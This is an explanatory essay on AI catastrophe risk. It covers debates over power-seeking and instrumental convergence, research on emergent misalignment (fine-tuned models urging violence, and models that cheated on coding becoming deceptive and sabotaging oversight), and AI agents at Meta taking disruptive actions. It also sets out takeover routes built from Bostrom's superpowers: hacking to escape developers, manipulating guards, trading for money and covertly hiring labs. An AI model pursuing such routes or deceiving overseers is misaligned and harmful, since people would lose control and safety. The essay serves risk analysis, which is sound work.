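Thorstad also doubts that counting states is informative. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103. By the same counting, most agents would go there voluntarily, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The original argument depends on the number of states, so its defenders can't reply that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting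 states as much the same without giving up that argument.

A trained agent also has one particular set of rewards. An agent with those rewards shuffled would be a different agent, one that developers may have been very unlikely to produce. These objections seem to rule out treating the theorems as forecasts, but they don't affect the simpler observation about the coffee robot, which doesn't rely on counting.

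### What a random agent would choose

Gallow grants the believers more than most critics do. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody has designed. He treats her desires as, in effect, a random draw from all possible ones and asks what she would probably choose.

If Sia faces a single choice between two actions with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would gain her resources or protect her life. When there are more than two actions, she leans slightly towards those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, her probabilities of choosing three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. When she faces a series of choices, she also leans towards keeping her present desires and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases he does find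 give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

One of those biases is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

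Gallow's result is less comforting than it sounds. If a superintelligence were as likely to take over the world as to leave it alone, nobody should build one. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first such agent would be more than enough to worry about. In practice the agent would have many more than two options, most of which would presumably not involve taking over the world. But it would also make many choices, and people might not survive a single bad one.

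Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and their probabilities. A living agent can usually get whatever outcome its death would bring by simply doing nothing, and it has other options too. So a random agent is at least as likely to choose survival as death when survival requires no sacrifice. Some resources might improve an agent's chances whatever it wants, in which case any agent that cares about anything would take them if it could do so without giving anything up.

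Most real choices involve trade-offs, so it may be impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, with the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will take the first option, because it can rule out the outcome it hates. An agent that wants just one outcome will take the second, because it then has a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%. To predict an agent's choice, we need to know which outcomes it prefers, not only that it wants power.

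The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would find that attractive, and some would take large risks to get it. Convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of total control, and of little use for one with equally strong rivals.

In Tarsney's account, one agent can have power without others losing it. If several friends ordering pizza would each go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Seeking power means disempowering others mainly when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AI agents would have anything like random goals, which many sceptics deny.

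### Drives from evolution

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that this wish evolved in humans because our ancestors had to compete to survive and reproduce. Machines have no such history, so in their view an AI would have no reason to want power unless somebody gave it one.

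In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) extends this argument to language models. Living things must constantly maintain themselves or die, and natural selection has eliminated those that failed to do so. A language model produces answers for people, and if its power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. Developers and users have selected language models for usefulness, so their typical fault is flattery. Heylighen accepts that criminals might misuse AI and that a helpful system might do something unethical in pursuing a user's goal, but he dismisses the idea that AI would want to rule or exterminate people.

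The usual reply is that the coffee robot doesn't need to fear death, only to have a goal and see that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. People evolved to want to survive even when they have nothing left to do, whereas an AI might want to survive only until it had finished its task. It could still come into conflict with anyone who tried to interrupt it.

Heylighen objects that convergence assumes one fixed goal determines everything an agent does, but no agent could search all possible actions for the ones that serve the goal best. Even a chess game has about 10^88 possible sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. Intelligent agents therefore rely on many learned values to decide what is worth considering, and a language model learns these values from human writing. Heylighen says that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would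 never suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. For the same reason, he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because programs that pursue a single goal beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences. An agent also wouldn't need a complete list of possible obstacles to notice the person reaching for the switch. Heylighen is right that systems trained on human text don't get their aims at random, but human writing also contains a great deal of ambition and cruelty.

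### Insecure code and cruel answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training could bring out some of that cruelty. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or recommended eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

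A model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). In a control experiment, the training examples presented the same sort of code as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. This suggested that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself.

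Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money fast. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had the same effect, even without examples to copy, and some models then referred to a "bad boy" character in their written reasoning. The team identified a pattern of activity inside the model that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The model trained on insecure code recovered after further training on only about 200 harmless examples.

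Later work has confirmed the effect but complicated the explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% across four models and three fields. Nadaf found that something like the persona was already present in one medium-sized model before any bad training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow bad habit. Adding it to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. However, he couldn't reproduce Betley's control result, because models trained on the educational version gave slightly more misaligned answers than those trained on plain insecure code.

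Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far 822 test questions were from the bad training examples in the original model's internal representation. The farther away a question was, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Changing only the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, which is more than one would expect if the model had switched to an evil character.

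The character, if there is one, isn't very consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some of these models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models that misbehaved equally often could do so in quite different ways. They also warn that reported rates of misbehavior depend on the questions and on which model grades the answers.

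These experiments produced malicious-sounding behaviour that nobody had specifically trained, which weakens Heylighen's claim that a model's learned values make unethical answers practically impossible. But the training was artificial, and none of the experiments produced a system that pursued human suffering as a goal over any length of time. When Wang and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. If bad behaviour spreads from one field to others because models learn traits together, good behaviour may spread too.

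### People who want harm

A malicious person could use a superintelligence to cause harm, and explaining this threat requires no theory of the machine's motives. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. A historian Nielsen quotes says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the sect's attacks killed only dozens. Most groups with such aims have been even less competent, and Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would give them the ability they lack.

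Developers train models to refuse this kind of help, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will hold. Armies and some idealists will want systems without limits, and people can cheaply retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. One capable system without safeguards would be enough to help the next such sect.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* considers a wider range of human decisions. He ranks war as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility, and thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship is less plausible but nearly as severe. He says these ratings are first impressions. In one of his scenarios, AI-driven propaganda favours ideologies that glorify suffering, and these shape the future permanently. He also draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios. Going by the medians,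 about 40% went to war, misuse and "other" combined, but the researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7.

### Nearly right and exactly backwards

A system could also cause suffering because its developers had almost succeeded in giving it human values. Suppose they give every possible future a score, with 100 for a flourishing world, 0 for an empty one and −100 for a world full of people in agony. A system that only makes paperclips ignores the score and leaves an empty world. Another system might learn the score, which requires a very good understanding of what people value. If a programming error then reverses the score's sign, that system will work towards −100.

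Something similar has happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a bug reversed the reward while researchers at OpenAI were training a language model. Human raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

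A goal can also be nearly right without being reversed. If a system values keeping people alive but gives no weight to how they feel, it might keep them alive even when they would much rather die. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that a slightly misaligned AI could therefore be worse than a paperclip maker. Yudkowsky has suggested keeping the first very powerful systems well away from such designs, for instance by giving them limited tasks instead of a full description of human values that they could get backwards.

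Near misses are probably rare. A complete reversal would normally show up in the first test, as long as the system was still weak enough for someone to correct it. Subtler errors would be harder to spot, but most would deprive people of something they value without causing them agony. But the chance of a near miss should at first rise as developers get better at describing what people want.

### Threats between machines

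Suffering could also become a bargaining tool. A superintelligence that wants resources could threaten to torture people unless another one, which its developers have successfully taught to care about people, hands over some of its own. The first has no interest in torture and would rather not carry out the threat. But if the second refuses, the first may do it anyway, so that others will take its next threat seriously.

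Suppose that giving in would transfer 10 units of resources to the threatener and that carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit. The threatener then gains on average if the victim gives in more than one time in 11. There would be no reason to threaten a victim that would never give in and could prove it. But if the victim were bluffing, or the threatener doubted its proof, people could suffer because of a mistake in negotiation.

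An agent that cares only about paperclips can't be moved by threats against people, so this danger exists partly because somebody has aligned one of the systems. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, proposed giving an aligned system a surrogate goal, an extra concern about something worthless. If the system minded the destruction of a certain kind of token as much as torture, an opponent could threaten the tokens instead, and nobody would get hurt if negotiations failed. It isn't clear that anyone could reliably build in such a goal, or that an opponent would accept the substitute.

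### Why the difference matters

Most theorists expect indifference more than malice because malice requires a very specific aim. Few of the things a system might pursue involve people, and fewer still require people to suffer or to do well. On their book's website, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would most likely use up the Earth for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process.

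That reasoning treats a system's aims as something like a random draw. The more those aims come from human writing, or from developers' attempts to describe human values, the more likely they are to concern people, for better or worse. Sceptics who reject that assumption to argue that AI will be kind therefore also lose one of the best reasons for thinking that it won't be cruel, since a model can learn human malice. Even so, among people who expect catastrophe, the argument from indifference has far more support than any argument from malice.

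A system's motive would matter a great deal to survivors. An indifferent system might ignore a group on a remote island until it had a use for the island. A system whose aims conflicted with people's would look for anyone who might interfere with it, but could stop once nobody was able to. People might even be able to bargain with it if they could make themselves useful or prove they were harmless. A malicious system would have a reason to hunt for the last survivors if it wanted people dead, or to keep them alive if it wanted them to suffer.

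Some researchers treat the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which they call an s-risk, as separate from the risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction from indifference is 10% and the chance of lasting, deliberate torture is one in 10,000, though nobody has good grounds for either number. Torture would then deserve as much weight as extinction only if it were at least 1,000 times as bad. Some people believe it could be, since it might involve far more people than are alive today and last for a very long time. Others don't think the two outcomes can be compared on one scale.

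### Whoever holds the power

Nielsen thinks the main danger of a superintelligence is the power it would give whoever wielded it, human or machine, and that arguments about what it would want distract people from this. Deep knowledge of nature tends to be useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to modern electronics and medicine and helped make nuclear weapons possible. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", some cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a technology exists. If it is true, a superintelligence might discover in a few years a technology that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found.

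On this view, many sceptics find rogue machines implausible and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear. Nielsen also criticises people who work on alignment for making AI easier to sell by making it more controllable, which speeds up its development. In Nielsen's view, their work does little to protect the world from what AI's owners might do with it. The owners could do harm without wanting to destroy humanity. Nielsen points out that colonial powers often destroyed indigenous peoples out of indifference, because those peoples were in the way.

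His point about sceptics is good, since a perfectly obedient system could still give a sect or a dictator what they lack. His criticism of alignment research is less convincing. It assumes that the research adds more danger by speeding up dangerous technology than it removes by making the machines themselves safer, and Nielsen doesn't try to measure either effect. He acknowledges that an aligned superintelligence might also help to find defences, but doubts that institutions could keep up.

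He doesn't claim to know that a recipe for ruin exists. He compares the present debate to early disputes about global warming, when good scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. In a private exchange, he and a friend he greatly respects disagreed completely about whether the world is vulnerable in this way, and neither could prove the other wrong. They disagreed about what technology makes possible, so an account of a machine's motives could not have settled the matter.

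## What a superintelligence might be able to do

In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI system trying to take control of the world: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that field. This is a harder test than DeepMind's standard, which compares the machine with tens of thousands of experts. A system could also lose a superpower without getting any worse, if other AI systems caught up.

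### Technology research

Technology research means finding out how things work and using that knowledge to build devices. Bostrom expected a system bent on conquest to use such research to develop weapons, surveillance and space transport. A far more capable system might make discoveries in months that would take human scientists decades. The strongest evidence that AI could do anything like this comes from mathematics.

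On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that the points where this function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an employee had asked Claude to attempt the problem earlier that year. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, a partial result that Anthropic published in August.

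Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

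Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. They ran these programs on an inert copy so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere with the check.

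Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before anyone understood it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It still assumes 13 statements without proving them outright.

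The same thing had happened on a larger scale in October, when OpenAI released 372 results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, described the central construction as "alien craziness". In chess, by contrast, experts can follow most of AlphaZero's moves. If a superintelligence's plan resembled these proofs, people might be less likely to recognise it from its early steps. They would also have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a plan in politics or engineering did what its author claimed.

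More results followed in the last week of November. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof that two n-by-n grids of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^3 for the method taught in schools. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, this is roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson was more surprised that the AI had also proved that no method can do better, a limit that applies to a superintelligence too.

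It is hard to say how much of this work still depends on people. Alpöge guided Claude for months and had been interested in the problem all his life, though Claude outpaced him towards the end. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes three researchers who found the first deterministic method for connecting all the points of a network with the shortest total length of links, in time proportional to the network's size. They wrote that AI had generated all their main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had checked and simplified the result.

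### From proofs to laboratories

Most technology takes equipment and time to develop, unlike a proof, which needs no equipment and which a computer can check at once. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and an engineer has to build the bridge. AI has contributed to the thinking part of laboratory science. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which groups of AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and rank one another's ideas. Those uses still have to be tested.

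*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI could help people with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

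The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so we can't learn much from the trial about who finishes. It also used models from mid-2025, and current models are far better. The result suggests that lack of manual skill was a bigger obstacle for these novices than lack of information. A superintelligence with trained staff or good robots would not face the same obstacle.

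### Building with molecules

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think a superintelligence could plausibly develop something like the molecular machines that the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler argued that these machines could build things by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. Factories that worked this way could in theory make almost anything cheaply, including weapons and more factories.

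Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that no machine could build things atom by atom, because its "fingers" would be too thick to fit around a single atom and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, and that this severely limits what they can make. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how capable such manufacturing systems might become.

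Genewein and colleagues likewise don't rule out that a superintelligence could cure ageing, copy human minds into computers or surround a star with solar collectors, but they say that even AI far beyond human level would not guarantee any of this. In his ranking of weapons that AI might improve, Martin puts nanoweapons among the long-term risks and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the near-term ones.

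Bostrom also estimates that the matter and energy we could reach through space travel could support at least 10^85 computing operations, enough to simulate 10^58 human lives. He thinks even a civilisation with human-level intelligence could eventually exploit these resources if it were patient, united and careful, and had no opponents.

These technologies may all be possible. But anyone whose threat model relies on molecular factories has to defend a claim about chemistry as well as one about AI. The claim about chemistry is unnecessary if the same system could do enough damage with software, money and existing factories.

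### Improving intelligence

A system that is very good at AI research doesn't need to start with the other abilities. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of a system that lacks social skills but uses its research skills to develop them. If it could keep doing this, its weaknesses would be temporary, which is why many readers of Bostrom consider the ability to improve intelligence the most important of the six.

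The mathematical results may be relevant here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company revealing it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process might soon reach it.

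Williams agrees that proving such a theorem resembles some of the mathematical work that improves AI models, but thinks nobody knows whether the skill will carry over. There are already a few direct examples of AI helping to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues report that it has found faster ways to multiply matrices, which takes up most of the computing in a neural network, and has improved circuits in chips that went into production. A record-breaking theorem about matrices may not help, however, because the exponent of 2.25 describes what happens as the matrices grow without limit. Several earlier record-holding methods were slower than ordinary ones at any size people use. The examples also don't show whether the gains are large enough to sustain themselves.

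### Hacking

Hacking usually involves finding a flaw in software and working out how to exploit it. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could use hacking to steal money and computing power, take over infrastructure and escape its developers' control. People already do most of these things, but skilled hackers are scarce and each can study only a few programs at a time. A far more capable system could run thousands of copies of itself and examine much of the world's software at once.

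AI is already strong at hacking, and has found nearly one thousand flaws in Linux. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. If the trend was accurate, other models would have reached the same level by about November. But losing seven months is serious for a company that takes a year to replace old software.

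Breaking the mathematics behind encryption would give an attacker much more access than a flaw in one program, because the same few methods protect bank transfers, software updates and private messages around the world. These methods are secure only if certain mathematical problems can't be solved quickly, which nobody has proved.

In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) writes that AI companies will soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking. He has specific information that it won't put any system now in use in imminent danger. He has also heard rumours of more dangerous breakthroughs, which he can't confirm but takes seriously. He thinks it would be astonishingly lucky if every current method of encryption survived AI mathematicians that are now better than human ones.

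Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Genewein and colleagues expect both sides to spend more and more on AI as it gets cheaper. They also note that cheap copies of last year's model may not be good enough for defence if the attacker has this year's. None of the evidence shows how an AI would fare in a long campaign against alert defenders, who can disconnect machines, change passwords and call the police. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were bad at covering their tracks, and an AI would have to be much better at this to stay hidden for a year.

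### Strategy

Bostrom uses "strategy" to mean the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. A superhuman strategist might foresee which of two companies would win a race, which official would change her mind and which small action now would matter in five years. Nobody has a good test of this, because a five-year plan takes five years to evaluate. Researchers can measure forecasting more easily than the other parts of strategy.

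In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so this was effectively a tie.

The gap between the bots and the professionals narrowed unevenly. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, and 17.7 and 20 in the first two quarters of 2025. In the next comparison, in spring 2026, they trailed by only 1.25 points, though extrapolating from the previous four results would have suggested a widening gap.

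When Wilson ranked the professionals and bots individually, people still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another AI system came second.

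Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he explains that people rely on judgement partly because thorough research takes too long, while an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. The company's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. It also makes some of the same mistakes as human forecasters, such as being too confident or missing a connection.

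Tying with ten professionals is far from outdoing the rest of civilisation, and forecasting is only part of strategy. Forecasters on Metaculus are given the questions and usually don't have to worry that their answers will change the events. A strategist has to work out which questions matter and how an opponent will respond to the plan. De Neufville adds that decision-makers need more than a probability, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it.

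### Economic productivity

Money can buy computing power, equipment and people's time, so a system that could earn enough would need less of every other ability. Forecasting is one way to earn it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them, though his only evidence was what they told him.

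A system can exploit a small market's mistakes very profitably and still be unable to make a fortune from them. If the first system repeated its performance for another seven months, it would have about $114 billion, but that won't happen because Kalshi doesn't have enough people willing to take the other side of such large bets.

One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* worried that a trading AI might acquire trillions of dollars and give its owners enormous power. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they let one trader dominate them, and would go back to signing paper contracts in person. This seems plausible if the trader is conspicuous, but an AI that anticipated this reaction could stop at a few billion dollars or trade under many names.

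AI has been less impressive at replacing whole teams of workers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a plan, since abandoned, to reorganise Meta around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%. The agents had taken "large-scale, disruptive actions". Hospitals still employ radiologists, whom an AI pioneer once expected computers to replace, although AI has changed their work. Jobs include many tasks that nobody writes down, and an agent that does 95% of a job well may still need someone to watch for the other 5%.

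Genewein and colleagues expect much of today's cognitive work to become a commodity, something that many suppliers sell at similar quality and low prices. They call this cognitive industrialisation. This would make society richer but wouldn't necessarily make any one AI system rich, because competing systems would offer the same work for almost nothing, so a superintelligence would earn the most from things that only it could do.

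### Social manipulation

Bostrom thought a superintelligence could use social manipulation to win supporters, talk its way out of confinement and get people or governments to do what it wanted. Politicians, advertisers and fraudsters already manipulate people. A machine could talk to millions of people at once, remember every conversation and learn from each success.

The largest experiment so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three studies with almost 77,000 people. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and telling it to use certain tactics increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference.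 Giving people many factual claims worked best, but the models that did this also made more false ones.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Ten more tenfold increases at that rate would add about 16 points. That would be enough to decide most elections if the effect lasted and nobody argued back, but it's nothing like mind control. The estimate goes far beyond the data, and persuasion might level off much earlier.

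In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues showed about 26,000 people political messages written by 24 language models. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the advantage of larger models came from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best ones already did almost perfectly. A single message may leave little room for skill, whereas in a conversation the model can respond to objections.

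AI can also be more persuasive than ordinary people who are trying hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to talk quiz-takers into right or wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than they did. But the human persuaders weren't professional salespeople or con artists, and the stakes were small.

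All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier and measured opinions and quiz answers, which people can change with almost no consequences. Persuading an engineer to betray her employer is much harder, and researchers can't ethically run that experiment. A manipulator also doesn't need to persuade the average person. If one guard in a thousand would open the door, a system that could talk to all of them might need only ordinary persuasive skill and a way to find that guard.

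### How the abilities combine

The six abilities are more dangerous together than separately because each can make up for the lack of another. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* explained that a system that couldn't improve itself might still get smarter by persuading human researchers to do the work or, if it weren't unusually persuasive, by paying them well with money from trading or hacking.

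Bostrom makes a similar point about speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, distinguishes what each can do directly from what it can do indirectly. A fast mind and a large group of minds are good at different tasks. But either could eventually invent the other, so in the long run all three kinds could do the same things.

Some dangerous abilities also develop alongside useful ones, whether or not anyone intends it, and developers can't easily train one without the other. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that gets better at writing code may also get better at writing code that copies itself, and that a system that understands what people want may learn to manipulate them.

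Suppose a system is superhuman only at mathematics. It might make a mathematical discovery that lets it break some form of encryption, and so be able to hack. Hacking could bring in money, which could pay for a laboratory whose staff didn't know who employed them. The system would then have people doing experiments for it, even though it had no body and no social skills.

Each step could also fail. A bank might freeze the account, an employee might get suspicious, and experiments take months even with ample funding. But the system could try other routes to the same goal, and might be able to try several at once. So defenders would do better to protect the steps that many routes share, such as large payments and access to laboratories, than to guess which route a system would take.

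Combining abilities doesn't guarantee power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, observes that animal brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet no animal gained control of the planet, so such control must depend on more than intelligence.

### Superhuman at coding, ordinary elsewhere

Williams suggests that we could end up with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Mathematics is easier for an AI to practise, because it can attempt a million proofs overnight and learn from a checker which ones worked. It can't get nearly as much practice with real weddings, and guests may disagree about whether a wedding was a success.

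This is probably the main reason AI is further ahead in coding and mathematics than in most other work. Progress should be fastest where a computer can check the answers, slower where only people can judge them, and slowest where results take years or depend on an opponent who adapts. The evidence roughly fits. AI has overtaken people at proving theorems and is very strong at exploiting software, but it has only matched professional forecasters, whose questions take weeks or months to resolve. Persuasion fits less well. Opinions are quick to measure, yet larger models have brought only modest gains, perhaps because people don't change their minds easily.

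Genewein and colleagues expect AI capabilities to remain uneven as they approach human level, and to improve at different rates in different fields. A system that was superhuman only at coding wouldn't meet their definition of a superintelligence, but it could still be very dangerous. Most modern institutions run on software, and a system that could break into any of it could read its opponents' messages, steal from their accounts and shut down their equipment. For everything else, ordinary ability might be enough. People with ordinary social skills hire staff, rent buildings and buy supplies every day, and a system with stolen money could do the same.

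But uneven progress could also give people some warning, since an AI that is brilliant at hacking but poor at understanding people might reveal itself early. Aaronson hopes that the present surge will stay within "hard math problems". He and other computer scientists now expect AI to solve problems that they thought would outlast their careers, but nobody yet knows how much of that ability will carry over to a laboratory, a market or a war.

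## Limits that bind any intelligence

A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light or predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, however good its reasoning. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on such a system: physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner can lose a game that starts out unbalanced. A perfect chess player with only a king left can't win, whoever the opponent is. But a machine wouldn't have to be all-powerful to take over the world, so the limits that matter are those that would hinder a takeover.

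### Physics and logic

Light takes at least 57 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person would experience this as almost 16 hours, so its copies in the two cities would have to act fairly independently. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information (Landauer's principle), a maximum speed for computation (Bremermann's limit) and a maximum amount of information that a region of a given size and energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound).

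These limits would do little to prevent a takeover, because people face them too and are much further from reaching them. For example, light travels 2.5 million times faster than the fastest human nerve signals, which move at about 120 metres a second.

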